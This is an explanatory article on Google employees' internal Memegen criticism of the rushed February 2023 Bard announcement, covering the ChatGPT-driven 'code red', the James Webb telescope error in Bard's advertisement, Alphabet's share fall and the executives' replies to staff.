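# Google employees' criticism of the Bard announcement on Memegen, February 2023

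## Google before the announcement: ChatGPT, the code red and Memegen

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. CNBC then reported that Google employees were calling the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on Memegen, an internal message board where staff post captioned images and vote on them. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, although two of its own reviewers had advised against it, and renamed it Gemini in 2024.

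Before the "rushed" Bard announcement, Google had moved more slowly, building chatbots for years and keeping them almost entirely in-house. Most of the change in its attitude to risk came in the roughly ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and the announcement.

### Language models and their errors

Bard and ChatGPT each run on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. It answers a question by adding one plausible word at a time until the answer is complete. Training rewards text that matches the patterns of written language, which a false sentence can do as well as a true one. The basic procedure does not check sentences against facts, so errors sound as confident as correct answers. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. The training text also contains prejudice and abuse, which the program can reproduce.

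Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared such a model to a child who feels obliged to answer and so makes up something "that sounds plausible" (*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article carried by Fox Business). Developers can partly address the problem by connecting the model to search results, or by training it to say when it doesn't know, which Reid said Google was doing. Neither method had eliminated the problem by the time of Bard. In an April 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said, "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem."

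### Meena and LaMDA

Google could have released a chatbot to the public well before 2023. The engineer Daniel De Freitas began building one, called Meena, as a side project around 2018, and Google reported in a 2020 paper that it had trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The team asked for at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said they refused because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles Pichai had announced in 2018. A company spokesman told the Journal only that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

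Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar programs. The team added data and computing power and renamed the model LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. In May 2021 Pichai showed a conference audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to demonstrate LaMDA publicly and add it to Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. Executives allowed experiments with Assistant but no public demonstration, and both men left in late 2021 to found a startup.

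Google again considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom the company later fired for publishing conversations with the model and claiming that it was sentient, told the Journal that Google dropped the idea once his claims began to cause trouble internally. In August 2022, Google began offering outsiders a few tightly structured LaMDA demonstrations through an app called AI Test Kitchen.

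There were several reasons for this caution, and they are hard to separate. Some employees were thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Google's spokesman pointed to the gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives also feared for the company's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that people have less reason to click on advertising links when a chatbot answers their query in a few neat sentences, and that digital ads had supplied more than 80 percent of Google's revenue in 2021.

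Google's caution about products did not make it open about risk. In 2020 it blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 carried by Communications Today. Gebru said that Google fired her. Google denied this and said the research was not rigorous enough. Mitchell was no longer at Google by February 2021. Google later promised to double its AI ethics staff, but Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher there, recalled "a scary time" for those who stayed, because their job was to tell colleagues that a product was not ready.

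Before ChatGPT, Google had safety reasons not to release a public chatbot, and business reasons too, because a chatbot threatened its reputation and its advertising. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the company's restraint before 2022 came from principle. After ChatGPT, business considerations favored release and no longer supported the safety argument.

### December 2022 and the code red

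OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a Google all-hands meeting about a week later, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while". CNBC reported the exchange, and Entrepreneur relayed it along with the reply from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI work. Dean said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that hateful or false text from a chatbot would embarrass a startup, but from Google it could also make people doubt their search results.

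As an example of the underlying fault, Dean also told staff that models that are unsure might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs. Pichai called chatbots an area where Google needed to be "bold and responsible", according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022), and promised that 2023 would be a turning point. The staff pressure that CNBC recorded in December was thus to move faster. The workforce as a whole was not simply holding executives back, though nothing shows that the people who complained of falling behind were the ones who complained of haste in February.

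By 22 December the tone in the press had changed. Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022) relayed a story that Grant and Metz had broken in the Times. Citing a memo and an audio recording, they reported that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Google had reassigned teams in research, Trust and Safety (which handles abuse and harmful content) and other departments to help develop and release AI products until a company conference in May.

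Who declared the code red is in dispute. Grant and Metz attributed it to Google's management, and a later Times report named Pichai. In remarks that Search Engine Journal published, Pichai denied it ("did I issue a code red? No") but said other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. The dispute matters little, because Pichai confirmed in the same remarks that he was urging teams to move quickly, and the reassignments happened either way.

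Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, whose Responsible Innovation group checked products against the AI principles, attended and later described the meeting to her staff. She quoted Walker as saying "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." The Times reviewed a recording of Gennai, so the quotations are her version of what Walker said and may well be condensed. She also said that Walker told the executives to fast-track AI projects, and that some of them answered that they would maintain safety standards. Her group had by then listed the harms it expected from chatbots: false information, injury to users who become emotionally attached, and mass harassment online.

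Gennai's remarks that month are the clearest sign of how the standard moved. Google scores its products in several categories to measure whether they are ready for the public. In some, such as child safety, a product still had to reach 100 percent. Gennai told her group that Google might not have time for perfection elsewhere, and that on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". The quotation comes from Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. It is limited evidence about Bard, because Gennai was talking about products in general before Google had announced Bard, and because a fairness score measures bias, while the mistake that hurt Google in February was factual.

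In January, Deccan Herald carried the later Times report, which described an internal slide presentation on Google's plans to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The slides listed getting facts right, ensuring safety and eliminating misinformation as priorities for the search demonstration. For other products, Google would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. The presentation also provided for a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and said that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. It is unclear from these accounts which of the two standards would apply to a stand-alone chatbot like Bard.

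Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Some inside Google had better reasons to move quickly than fear of a rival. They thought public use would improve the technology faster than private testing. A former employee recalled that before the code red, engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced models and tried out ideas on other firms' systems instead. Nemade, who had seen Meena refused, welcomed some of the changes. The ethics staff objected that the new schedule left too little time to study what could go wrong.

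Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019, but Pichai invited them back to review the AI strategy. Microsoft added to the urgency in January by putting $10 billion into OpenAI (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). The press was already reporting that Microsoft planned a version of its Bing search engine with similar technology.

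On 20 January 2023, seventeen days before the Bard announcement, Alphabet said it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Pichai told employees that the cuts would "ensure that our people and roles are aligned with our highest priorities". The responsible AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programs. Less than two years earlier, the company had promised to expand its work on responsible AI. Three losses are too few to prove that Google singled the team out, and a spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority.

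### Memegen

Staff could comment on all this on Memegen, which two Google engineers, Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg, built in October 2010. The name is short for "meme generator". An employee picks or uploads an image, types a caption over it and posts it. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*, a New York Times article from 2024, gives the fullest description of how it works. People post under their work user names, so colleagues can see who made a joke about the chief executive. Employees voted memes up or down, so well-liked ones rose to the top and unpopular ones soon dropped out of sight. Everyone could see how popular a post was until Google began removing the downvotes and scores in 2024.

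Voting made Memegen something like an opinion poll. Christopher Fong, a former partnerships manager, recalled that in the years when Page and Brin spoke at all-hands meetings, employees rushed to Memegen during the meetings to post running commentary and vote on it. The habit continued under Pichai. The poll is unreliable because only those who visit the board vote, a funny caption probably beats a fair one, and downvotes can bury a minority view. A high score shows that many colleagues enjoyed or agreed with a post, but it is little evidence of what employees who never looked at the board thought. Because authors are identifiable, a harsh meme at the top of the board also shows that someone was willing to be seen posting it.

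Executives tolerated the ridicule and even publicised it. In their book *How Google Works*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive, and Jonathan Rosenberg praised the site for "cutting to the heart of controversies within the company", a passage Weinstein reproduced in *Eric Schmidt on Memegen and Google Culture*. In *Meme Dialects*, jefftk, a former colleague of the two founders, recalls that images from the board leaked in late 2012, before the book came out. Search Engine Land's *SEARCH LOLZ* described a batch that reached the news site BuzzFeed as mostly favourable to Google and rude about its rivals.

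Employees later used Memegen to joke about Google itself. In 2018, the Times reported that the company had paid the executive Andy Rubin $90 million in severance despite an accusation of sexual misconduct. One of the top posts after the report showed a game-show contestant showered with confetti, with a caption about getting caught harassing an employee.

In August 2019 Google issued community guidelines for internal discussion after what a spokeswoman, quoted by HR Dive, called "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms". The rules discouraged political argument at work and forbade trolling and name-calling. Employees could still "respectfully question and debate the company's activities", provided they did not make false or misleading statements that could undermine trust in Google's products (Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). Staff also received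 a one-click tool for flagging posts, Business Insider reported, and each message board got a moderator.

The first serious test came that October, over the hiring of Miles Taylor, a former official in the US Department of Homeland Security. *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold* (Gallagher, 2019) reported that moderators deleted at least two memes accusing Google's policy chief of misleading staff about Taylor's record. Google also removed a question about the appointment from Dory, the internal tool where employees submit and vote on questions for executives. The moderator argued that the rules barred personal attacks, "including memes that exist to humiliate" a co-worker. One software engineer called the moderation censorship, and a meme comparing the moderators to the interrogators in *The Matrix* stayed up.

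On that reading of the rules, an employee could mock a product or decision fairly safely but took more risk in mocking the person who made it. Several employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that the guidelines had limited the mailing lists and internal channels where people once voiced doubts openly, and that they saw the restrictions as a way to police speech.

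## 6 to 9 February 2023: the announcement, the telescope error and the fall in Alphabet's shares

### A blog post and two events

Google's teams were still working under the code red when Pichai announced Bard on Monday, 6 February 2023. In a post on the company's blog, *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) called Bard an "experimental conversational AI service" that would draw on the web for fresh answers.

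The post made few firm commitments. At first, only trusted testers whom Google had selected from outside the company could use Bard, and the public would get it "in the coming weeks". Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. Pichai promised to combine that feedback with internal testing until Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". An answer is grounded if a reliable source supports it. He also said that AI features would come to Google's search engine "soon".

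Microsoft held its event the next day at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, where it presented a new version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. It released a preview the same day (Microsoft, 2023). Access was limited and only on desktop computers at first, according to Goldman (2023) in *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*, but some people outside the company could try it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, declared that the "race starts today" in search. Bass (2023) described Bing as "little-used" and the event as an attempt to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, joined a call with investors that day about the opportunity in advertising, Google's main business (Microsoft, *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023).

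Google held its own event in Paris on Wednesday, 8 February. Reuters called the event a "launch event for Bard", though Google's promotional material had featured Maps, Translate, Shopping and Lens, its image-recognition app (Chrome Unboxed, 2023). Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, presented Bard and told the audience that with generative AI "the only limit to search will be your imagination". His example was a buyer weighing the pros and cons of different car models, according to Popular Science's *The highlights and lowlights from the Google AI event*. Much of the rest of the event covered 3D views in Maps, searching the contents of a phone's screen with Lens, and AI projects in the arts. Raghavan and his colleagues did not explain how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had explained this for Bing the day before.

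One live demonstration failed because nobody could find the phone for it. MarketBeat, a stock-market site, took this for a demonstration of Bard and reported that the presenter laughed nervously and said, "We can't find the phone." Gizmodo's *Google Bungles AI Reveal With Incorrect Webb Telescope Facts* confirmed that the phone was missing but didn't say what the presenter had meant to show on it. It also reported that Google removed the video from YouTube as soon as the event ended.

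### The telescope error

Pichai's post contained a short animation of Bard answering a question, which Google also published on Twitter as an advertisement. 9to5Google's *Google’s Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment* pointed out that this was the only explicit example of Bard at work that Google had shown on Monday. The user in the animation asks which "new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope" to tell a nine-year-old about. Webb, an infrared observatory, has been in space since 2021.

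Bard gave three answers. One mentioned "green pea" galaxies, and another mentioned galaxies more than 13 billion years old. According to the last, Webb took "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

Astronomers had photographed an exoplanet long before Webb launched in 2021. In 2004 the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile took an image of a planet about five times as massive as Jupiter, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). The planet orbits a brown dwarf, an object too light to shine as a normal star. The astronomers spent another year checking that the two objects moved together before they confirmed the finding in 2005. Gael Chauvin, who led the team, called it "the first planet that has ever been imaged outside of our solar system" in the observatory's announcement.

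The false sentence was probably a faulty paraphrase of a true one from NASA. On 1 September 2022 NASA announced Webb's first picture of an exoplanet, a gas giant called HIP 65426 b. "For the first time," the post began, astronomers had used Webb "to take a direct image of a planet outside our solar system". Here "for the first time" applies to the use of Webb. Moving "first" next to "image" gives "Webb took the first image of a planet outside our solar system", which is false. The headline was clearer, because it said that Webb had taken "Its First-Ever Direct Image" of such a world, but dropping "its" produces the same error. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory repeated the headline and opening sentence a day later (JPL's *NASA’s Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World* (2022)), so the wording was easy to find.

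A language model could easily make that change, because the false version reads as smoothly as the true one. Bard may have learned the wording in training or found it on the web while writing the answer. These explanations are plausible inferences from the similarity of the sentences; Google did not trace the answer to any document in its public reply.

Payload, a space industry newsletter, argued in *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* that Bard's phrasing was at fault and not its facts, because Webb had taken the first images of the planet HIP 65426 b. But according to NASA's post, astronomers discovered the planet with the Very Large Telescope in 2017 and took images of it then. Webb's picture was also not the first of an exoplanet taken from space, because the same post says the Hubble Space Telescope had already taken some. It was a first only for Webb. Payload is right that the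 error was small in wording, but Bard's answer would still have taught a nine-year-old something untrue.

The advertisement had been up for about two days before the press noticed the error. Several astronomers objected on Twitter, and The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) collected comments from two of them, Grant Tremblay and Bruce Macintosh. Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, wrote that he had imaged an exoplanet 14 years before Webb launched and suggested that Google find "a better example". Coulter then reported the error for Reuters on Wednesday, hours before the Paris event, when the advertisement already had more than 880,000 views. Olson wrote for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023), that the advertisement appeared only hours before the event,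 but the example was already in Pichai's post on Monday.

Journalists correcting Bard also made mistakes. Olson objected that Webb "didn't discover exoplanets", but Bard had not claimed that it did, and Gizmodo had to correct its definition of an exoplanet that afternoon. People evidently confuse these facts too, which makes it easier to see how a reviewer at Google could have passed the answer as correct.

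Jane Park, a Google spokesperson, told The Verge that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was "kicking off this week" with its trusted testers. Park repeated Pichai's promise of a "high bar" almost word for word. 9to5Google reported that by then Google was also asking all its employees to try Bard. Having testers put thousands of questions to a chatbot is a sensible way to find out where it fails, but it did not explain why the advertisement contained an error. Google had chosen that answer for publication, and one person could have checked it beforehand with a search engine.

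### The share figures

Alphabet's shares closed at $99.37 on Wednesday, down 7.68 percent, according to MarketBeat. That implies a loss of about $8.27 a share from Tuesday's close of about $107.64. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2023), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists 5,941 million Class A shares, 882 million Class B and 5,874 million Class C in April 2023, or about 12.7 billion in total. At that share count, Alphabet lost about $105 billion in market value.

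| Close | Share price | Change on the day | Market value lost since 7 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | $107.64 | | |
| 8 February | $99.37 | −7.7% | about $105 billion |
| 9 February | $95.01 | −4.4% | about $160 billion |
| 10 February | $94.57 | −0.5% | about $166 billion |

The last column is approximate because it applies the Class A price to every share and uses a share count from two months later. It is accurate enough to explain the figures in the press, which differ mainly because they are for different times.

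The 9 percent fall given in many reports was the low point during Wednesday's trading. At 11:26 a.m. in New York the price was $98.40, 8.6 percent below Tuesday's close, and it recovered slightly by the end of the day. Olson wrote incorrectly that the shares had balanced out by the close. The error may come from a Reuters report, carried by TechCentral, that the price was roughly flat in after-hours trading, which came after the day's loss.

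The "$100 billion" figure is the market value Alphabet lost on Wednesday, rounded down, and the "$160 billion" figure also includes Thursday, when the shares fell again. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) put the two-day loss at $170 billion, but it came out during Thursday's trading, when the shares were down as much as 5.1 percent. They closed slightly above that low.

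All of these are paper losses for shareholders. Google did not pay out $100 billion or have that much less to spend on Bard.

### How much of the fall the error caused

Headlines typically attributed the whole loss to one sentence about a telescope, as in Bove's (2023) *A robot's $100 billion error* and Olson's "$100B mistake". The timing partly supports this. Alphabet's shares fell on Wednesday, the day Reuters reported the error, and nearly three times the usual number of shares changed hands. They had not fallen in response to Monday's announcement or in the hours after Microsoft's event on Tuesday, when they reached $108.18.

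But the Paris event also took place on Wednesday. It began at 8:30 a.m. New York time, an hour before the stock market opened, and Reuters had reported the error shortly before. Investors therefore reacted to both in the same trading session, and daily prices cannot show how much each contributed to the fall. Reuters' explanation also changed during the day. During trading, *Wall St falls as policymakers' comments fan rate hike worries; Alphabet slumps* (Cherian, 2023) blamed the "disappointing debut" of Google's chatbot. After the close, Valetkevitch (2023) mentioned only the incorrect answer. The fuller Reuters report in TechCentral cited the error, an event that "failed to dazzle" and the worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

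Part of the loss came from a fall in the wider market, not from Bard. The Nasdaq index fell 1.7 percent after officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned of more interest-rate rises. If Alphabet had fallen only as much as the index, it would have lost about $23 billion. That figure somewhat overstates the market's effect, because Alphabet's own fall helped pull the index down. The loss from everything specific to the company was therefore perhaps $80 billion or slightly more.

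The analysts Reuters interviewed mostly talked about competition. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called the sell-off "ChatGPT driven" and said investors saw Bard as "playing major catchup", according to the version of the report carried by BusinessLIVE. Gil Luria of DA Davidson thought Google had been slow to put its AI into search and had then scrambled for weeks, which led to a rushed announcement and the wrong answer. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, thought the worry about competition might be overblown, because Bing was still "a far, far cry" from Google's search engine. Analysts' explanations on the day of a fall are educated guesses, but these fit what happened on Thursday, when Alphabet lost about another $55 billion in market value even though the telescope error was already a day old and widely known.

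Microsoft's demonstration contained more errors than Google's advertisement. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked it and published the results about a week later. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, had asked Bing for the main points of an earnings report from the clothing company Gap. Bing gave an adjusted operating margin (profit from operations as a share of sales) of 5.9 percent, but the figure in the report was 3.9 percent (Gordon 2023, *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). Bing also forecast sales growth in the low double digits, while Gap expected a decline.

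Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) examined the same material in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* They found that half the numbers in Bing's table comparing Gap with Lululemon were wrong, and that some appeared nowhere in the companies' reports. Bing had also listed a rock singer among Japan's top poets and given wrong opening hours for nightclubs in Mexico City. Across 12 prepared examples on Microsoft's website, they counted at least 21 places where Bing's text had no basis in the pages it cited. Willison, a software developer who publicised Brereton's findings, apologised to Bing for one mistaken accusation, about a vacuum cleaner that did have a 16-foot cord. Zhao and colleagues also found a second doubtful answer from Bard, about the months in which the constellation Orion is visible, which attracted far less attention than the telescope error.

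Microsoft's shares rose 4.2 percent on the day of this demonstration. Investors did not yet know about the errors, so the rise does not show that they would have forgiven them. The wrong figures were harder to spot than Bard's mistake, because viewers needed Gap's accounts to check them, and Microsoft had warned users that "surprises and mistakes are possible". Above all, Google had far more to lose in search than Microsoft did. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that investors were judging which chatbot was more accurate. The AI Incident Database quotes Brereton's verdict that Bing was "no better than Google's Bard".

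The shares' recovery also suggests that investors had feared Google was falling behind. In May, Google presented new AI tools at its developer conference, and within about a week Alphabet's shares rose 12 percent, adding $160 billion in value, Fortune (2023) reported. They had lost about the same amount on 8 and 9 February.

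## What employees wrote on Memegen, and how management answered

On Friday, 10 February, two days after the Paris event, CNBC reported that Google employees were criticising Pichai and the Bard announcement on Memegen. CMSWire's *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo* says CNBC's journalists had seen the messages and memes. Other outlets repeated five of the posts in enough detail to compare them.

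### The posts

One employee captioned a serious picture of Pichai, "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic." The employee then asked him to "return to taking a long-term outlook", according to Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*.

Another employee's caption began, "Sundar, and leadership, deserve a Perf NI". NI means "needs improvement", reportedly the lowest rating in a Google staff review. The employee called the executives "comically short sighted and un-Googlely in their pursuit of 'sharpening focus'". Googley is the company's word for the conduct and attitude it wants from staff. The employee apparently quoted "sharpening focus" to mock Pichai's layoff email of 20 January, which Google published as *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*. In it, Pichai called hard economic times "important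 moments to sharpen our focus, reengineer our cost base".

A third post showed a bird doing a facepalm, with the caption "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us". Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023) described a fourth, which showed Google's "G" logo on a burning dumpster above the words "How everything's felt since last year".

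The last was a joke about the share price. According to Thurrott's *Report Details Google's Embarrassment Over AI Flub*, the employee wrote that "firing 12,000 people" lifted the price by 3 percent, while "one rushed AI presentation" cut it by 8 percent. Business Insider's *Google employees are internally mocking the company's Bard AI chatbot announcement* (2023) summarizes the joke but puts the fall at 9 percent or more, roughly the stock's low that day.

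### Bard, the layoffs and harm to users

The authors had four main complaints, and several made more than one of them.

| Complaint | Posts | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | "Dear Sundar", facepalming bird, share-price joke | "rushed", "in a panic" |
| Poor preparation | "Dear Sundar" | "botched" |
| Short-term thinking | "Dear Sundar", Perf NI | "myopic", "comically short sighted" |
| The layoffs | "Dear Sundar", share-price joke, Perf NI (by allusion) | "the layoffs", "firing 12,000 people", "sharpening focus" |

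The burning dumpster meme doesn't fit any of these rows. Its caption doesn't identify anyone to blame, and "since last year" refers to a period that began before both the layoffs and the announcement.

Only the post with the bird is about Bard alone. The Perf NI post does not mention Bard, and it mocks a phrase from the layoff email. BGR's *Google's Own Employees Think Bard, Its ChatGPT Competitor, Is Being 'Rushed'* nevertheless took "comically short-sighted" as a description of the announcement. D'Cruze (2023), in *'Google was hesitant'*, similarly wrote that employees had found the entire event "un-Googley", although in the posts that outlets quoted, the word describes the leadership. CNBC may have seen other posts that applied it to Bard. But the five posts seem to express anger at executives, three weeks after the layoffs, at least as much as criticism of Bard.

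It was reasonable for employees to judge the layoffs and the Bard announcement together, because Pichai had linked layoffs to AI. In the layoff email, he wrote that Google would have to make "tough choices" to take full advantage of its opportunities, including its early investments in AI. He added that "being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others" and promised new AI products soon. Employees who had just lost colleagues for the sake of those priorities then saw the first big product of the year fail in its own advertisement.

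None of the five employees mentioned harm to users, and their captions described nothing like the dangers the Responsible Innovation group had listed in December. "Botched" could equally refer to the telescope error, the missing phone or the thin presentation. The employee who posted the bird meme objected that haste had made Google look weak to investors. Someone with that objection could still wish Google had released a chatbot a year earlier.

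Business Insider reported that a former Google engineer had accused the company on Twitter of not taking AI seriously, because it announced Bard alongside other products at an event away from its main campus. This was nearly the opposite of accusing Google of haste. Android Authority concluded that employees thought Bard wasn't "ready for primetime". Some surely did, and one internal note called Bard "worse than useless", but the captions on the five posts that Android Authority quoted were about strategy, competence and reputation, not how well the chatbot worked.

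### One report and few numbers

Every account of these posts is based on the CNBC article, so repetition by other outlets does not confirm them. CNBC chose which posts to describe, and presumably got them from employees willing to show them to a journalist. Such employees are more likely to pass on criticism than support. It is unclear from the reports how many people wrote critical posts, or whether anyone posted in support of the announcement.

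The news reports are also vague about votes. BGR wrote that "Dear Sundar" received "many upvotes" and that the Perf NI and bird posts were "highly rated", phrases that could cover a wide range. The popular posts in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) had between about 50 and a little over 400 votes. More than 4,000 employees liked a 2024 post in praise of Memegen, according to WRAL, but even that would be a small minority of the staff. About 80,000 employees had tested Bard by 21 March, according to Prakash's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (2023), and 4,000 is 5 percent of the testers alone.

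Computing reported CNBC's finding that the usually light-hearted board had turned serious that week. It is hard to know how unusual this was without a count from an ordinary week. In 2026, an employee told 404 Media that colleagues had posted between the "high hundreds" and thousands of memes against AI over the previous year, and that the number rose sharply around product announcements. Some mockery after a big announcement is normal on Memegen, though the comparison with 2023 is loose because Google's staff may have been more tired of AI by 2026.

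The captions are also jokes, which exaggerate and often depend on shared knowledge. Business Insider (2024) reported that one of the board's top posts during the 2024 US election was a fake newspaper with the headline "Nothing Happened", a joke about the company's restrictions on political posts. The call for a Perf NI was probably not a considered proposal about Pichai's performance review.

Readers could not check the posts for themselves. One reason, a reporter explained in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, was that publishing an original image might help management find the person who leaked it, so the reporter had rebuilt each meme from scratch. CNBC may have had similar worries.

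*Despite a rocky start, Google's A.I. chatbot Bard could beat out Microsoft's* (Sraders, 2023), published the same day as CNBC's report, quoted a Google employee who worked on AI. The employee confirmed that Google had shortened the timelines of its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly", and said staff were discussing the error informally at work. This supports the charge of haste, but it comes from one anonymous person, who did not say that colleagues were angry.

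The posts are better evidence of how strongly some employees felt than of how many others agreed, which is unknown. At least two employees criticised Pichai by name, under their own user names and soon after a round of layoffs, and enough colleagues voted for their posts to make them prominent.

### Hennessy's remark and the call for testers

Google did not immediately answer Business Insider's question about the reaction inside the company. John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet's board and a former president of Stanford University, spoke at a California summit held by the investment firm Celesta Capital on Monday, 13 February, five days after the demonstration had gone wrong. He said Google had hesitated to turn Bard into a product because "it didn't think it was really ready for a product yet", according to Tan, in *Google didn't think its Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product*. But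 he called it "a great piece of technology" as "a demonstration vehicle". He declined to comment on the public's reaction to Bard.

Hennessy, unlike the employees who posted the memes, talked about users. He said Bard was still giving wrong answers, and that a company should not release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things" (Coleman, *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet*). He thought generative AI was one to two years away from being truly useful to the broader public. ChatGPT had impressed him by getting a lot right, "at least at a fairly superficial level".

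Journalists disagreed about whether Hennessy meant that Google was still hesitant. D'Cruze thought he did. ITPro, in *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, took the remark to describe Google before it changed its strategy, which better fits Hennessy's use of the past tense. ITPro also wrote that Google had considered Bard too immature even for a public demonstration, but Hennessy had praised Bard for that use.

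On either reading, Hennessy did not argue that Bard had become ready in the meantime. His remark gives some support to the complaint about haste, although he chaired the board rather than running the project, and he introduced the remark with "I think". Google also has a reasonable defence, because it had announced an experiment for trusted testers, and a company can test a technology in public view without pretending that it is finished. ITPro noted that nobody outside Google knew whether the company had always planned on the February date, but the code red and the shortened timelines make that unlikely.

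That same week, Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, in a memo that leaked on Wednesday, 15 February, CMSWire reported. He called this a "dogfood", the industry's word for having staff use their company's product before customers do. Roughly 80,000 employees took part, so if each gave the time he asked for, Google got between 160,000 and 320,000 hours of testing. This was a practical response to the criticism of poor preparation, though it came after the announcement.

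In the memo, Pichai also partly answered the charge of panic. "Some of our most successful products were not first to market," he wrote, adding that they had succeeded because they met important needs and earned trust over time. This was consistent with the criticism in "Dear Sundar." But Google had announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event, which suggests that it did care about being first.

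### The all-hands meeting of 2 March

Employees used the question tool Dory to challenge the executives at an all-hands meeting on Thursday, 2 March. CNBC obtained audio of the meeting, so the executives' replies are better documented than the memes, although CNBC again chose the excerpts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product team, spoke at an all-hands meeting for the first time.

One employee called the first public demonstration "demoralizing", pointed to the fall in the share price and the press coverage, and asked, "What really happened?" Krawczyk said such questions "can be fair" but wanted to "reiterate the fact that Bard has not launched" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Krawczyk added that Google had told the world it was experimenting and that there was "a lot of excitement in the industry right now".

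The employee had asked about an advertisement that Google had published worldwide, so Krawczyk's point that the public could not yet use Bard was true but did not answer the question. Krawczyk did not say who chose the telescope answer, whether anyone checked it, or why any check failed. Two years later Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, called the error "an innocent mistake" in a Wired interview that Quartz relayed. She was denying bad intent, which few people had suspected, and the phrase does not explain how the error got into the advertisement.

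In another question, an employee wrote that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models", good at producing human-sounding text but poor at making sure it was true. The employee asked why the first big application should then be search, which is "about finding true information". This question was much closer to a concern for users than any of the five memes.

Krawczyk replied, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." For search, he said, "we already have a product for that". He described Bard as a "creative companion" for imagination and curiosity, but conceded, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." Google had built an internal feature called "Search It" for those users. Search Engine Land's *Google: 'Bard is not Search'* reported that the team was also working on ways to tell users how confident Bard was in an answer, and that a "view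 other drafts" tab would steer people away from treating one answer as a search result.

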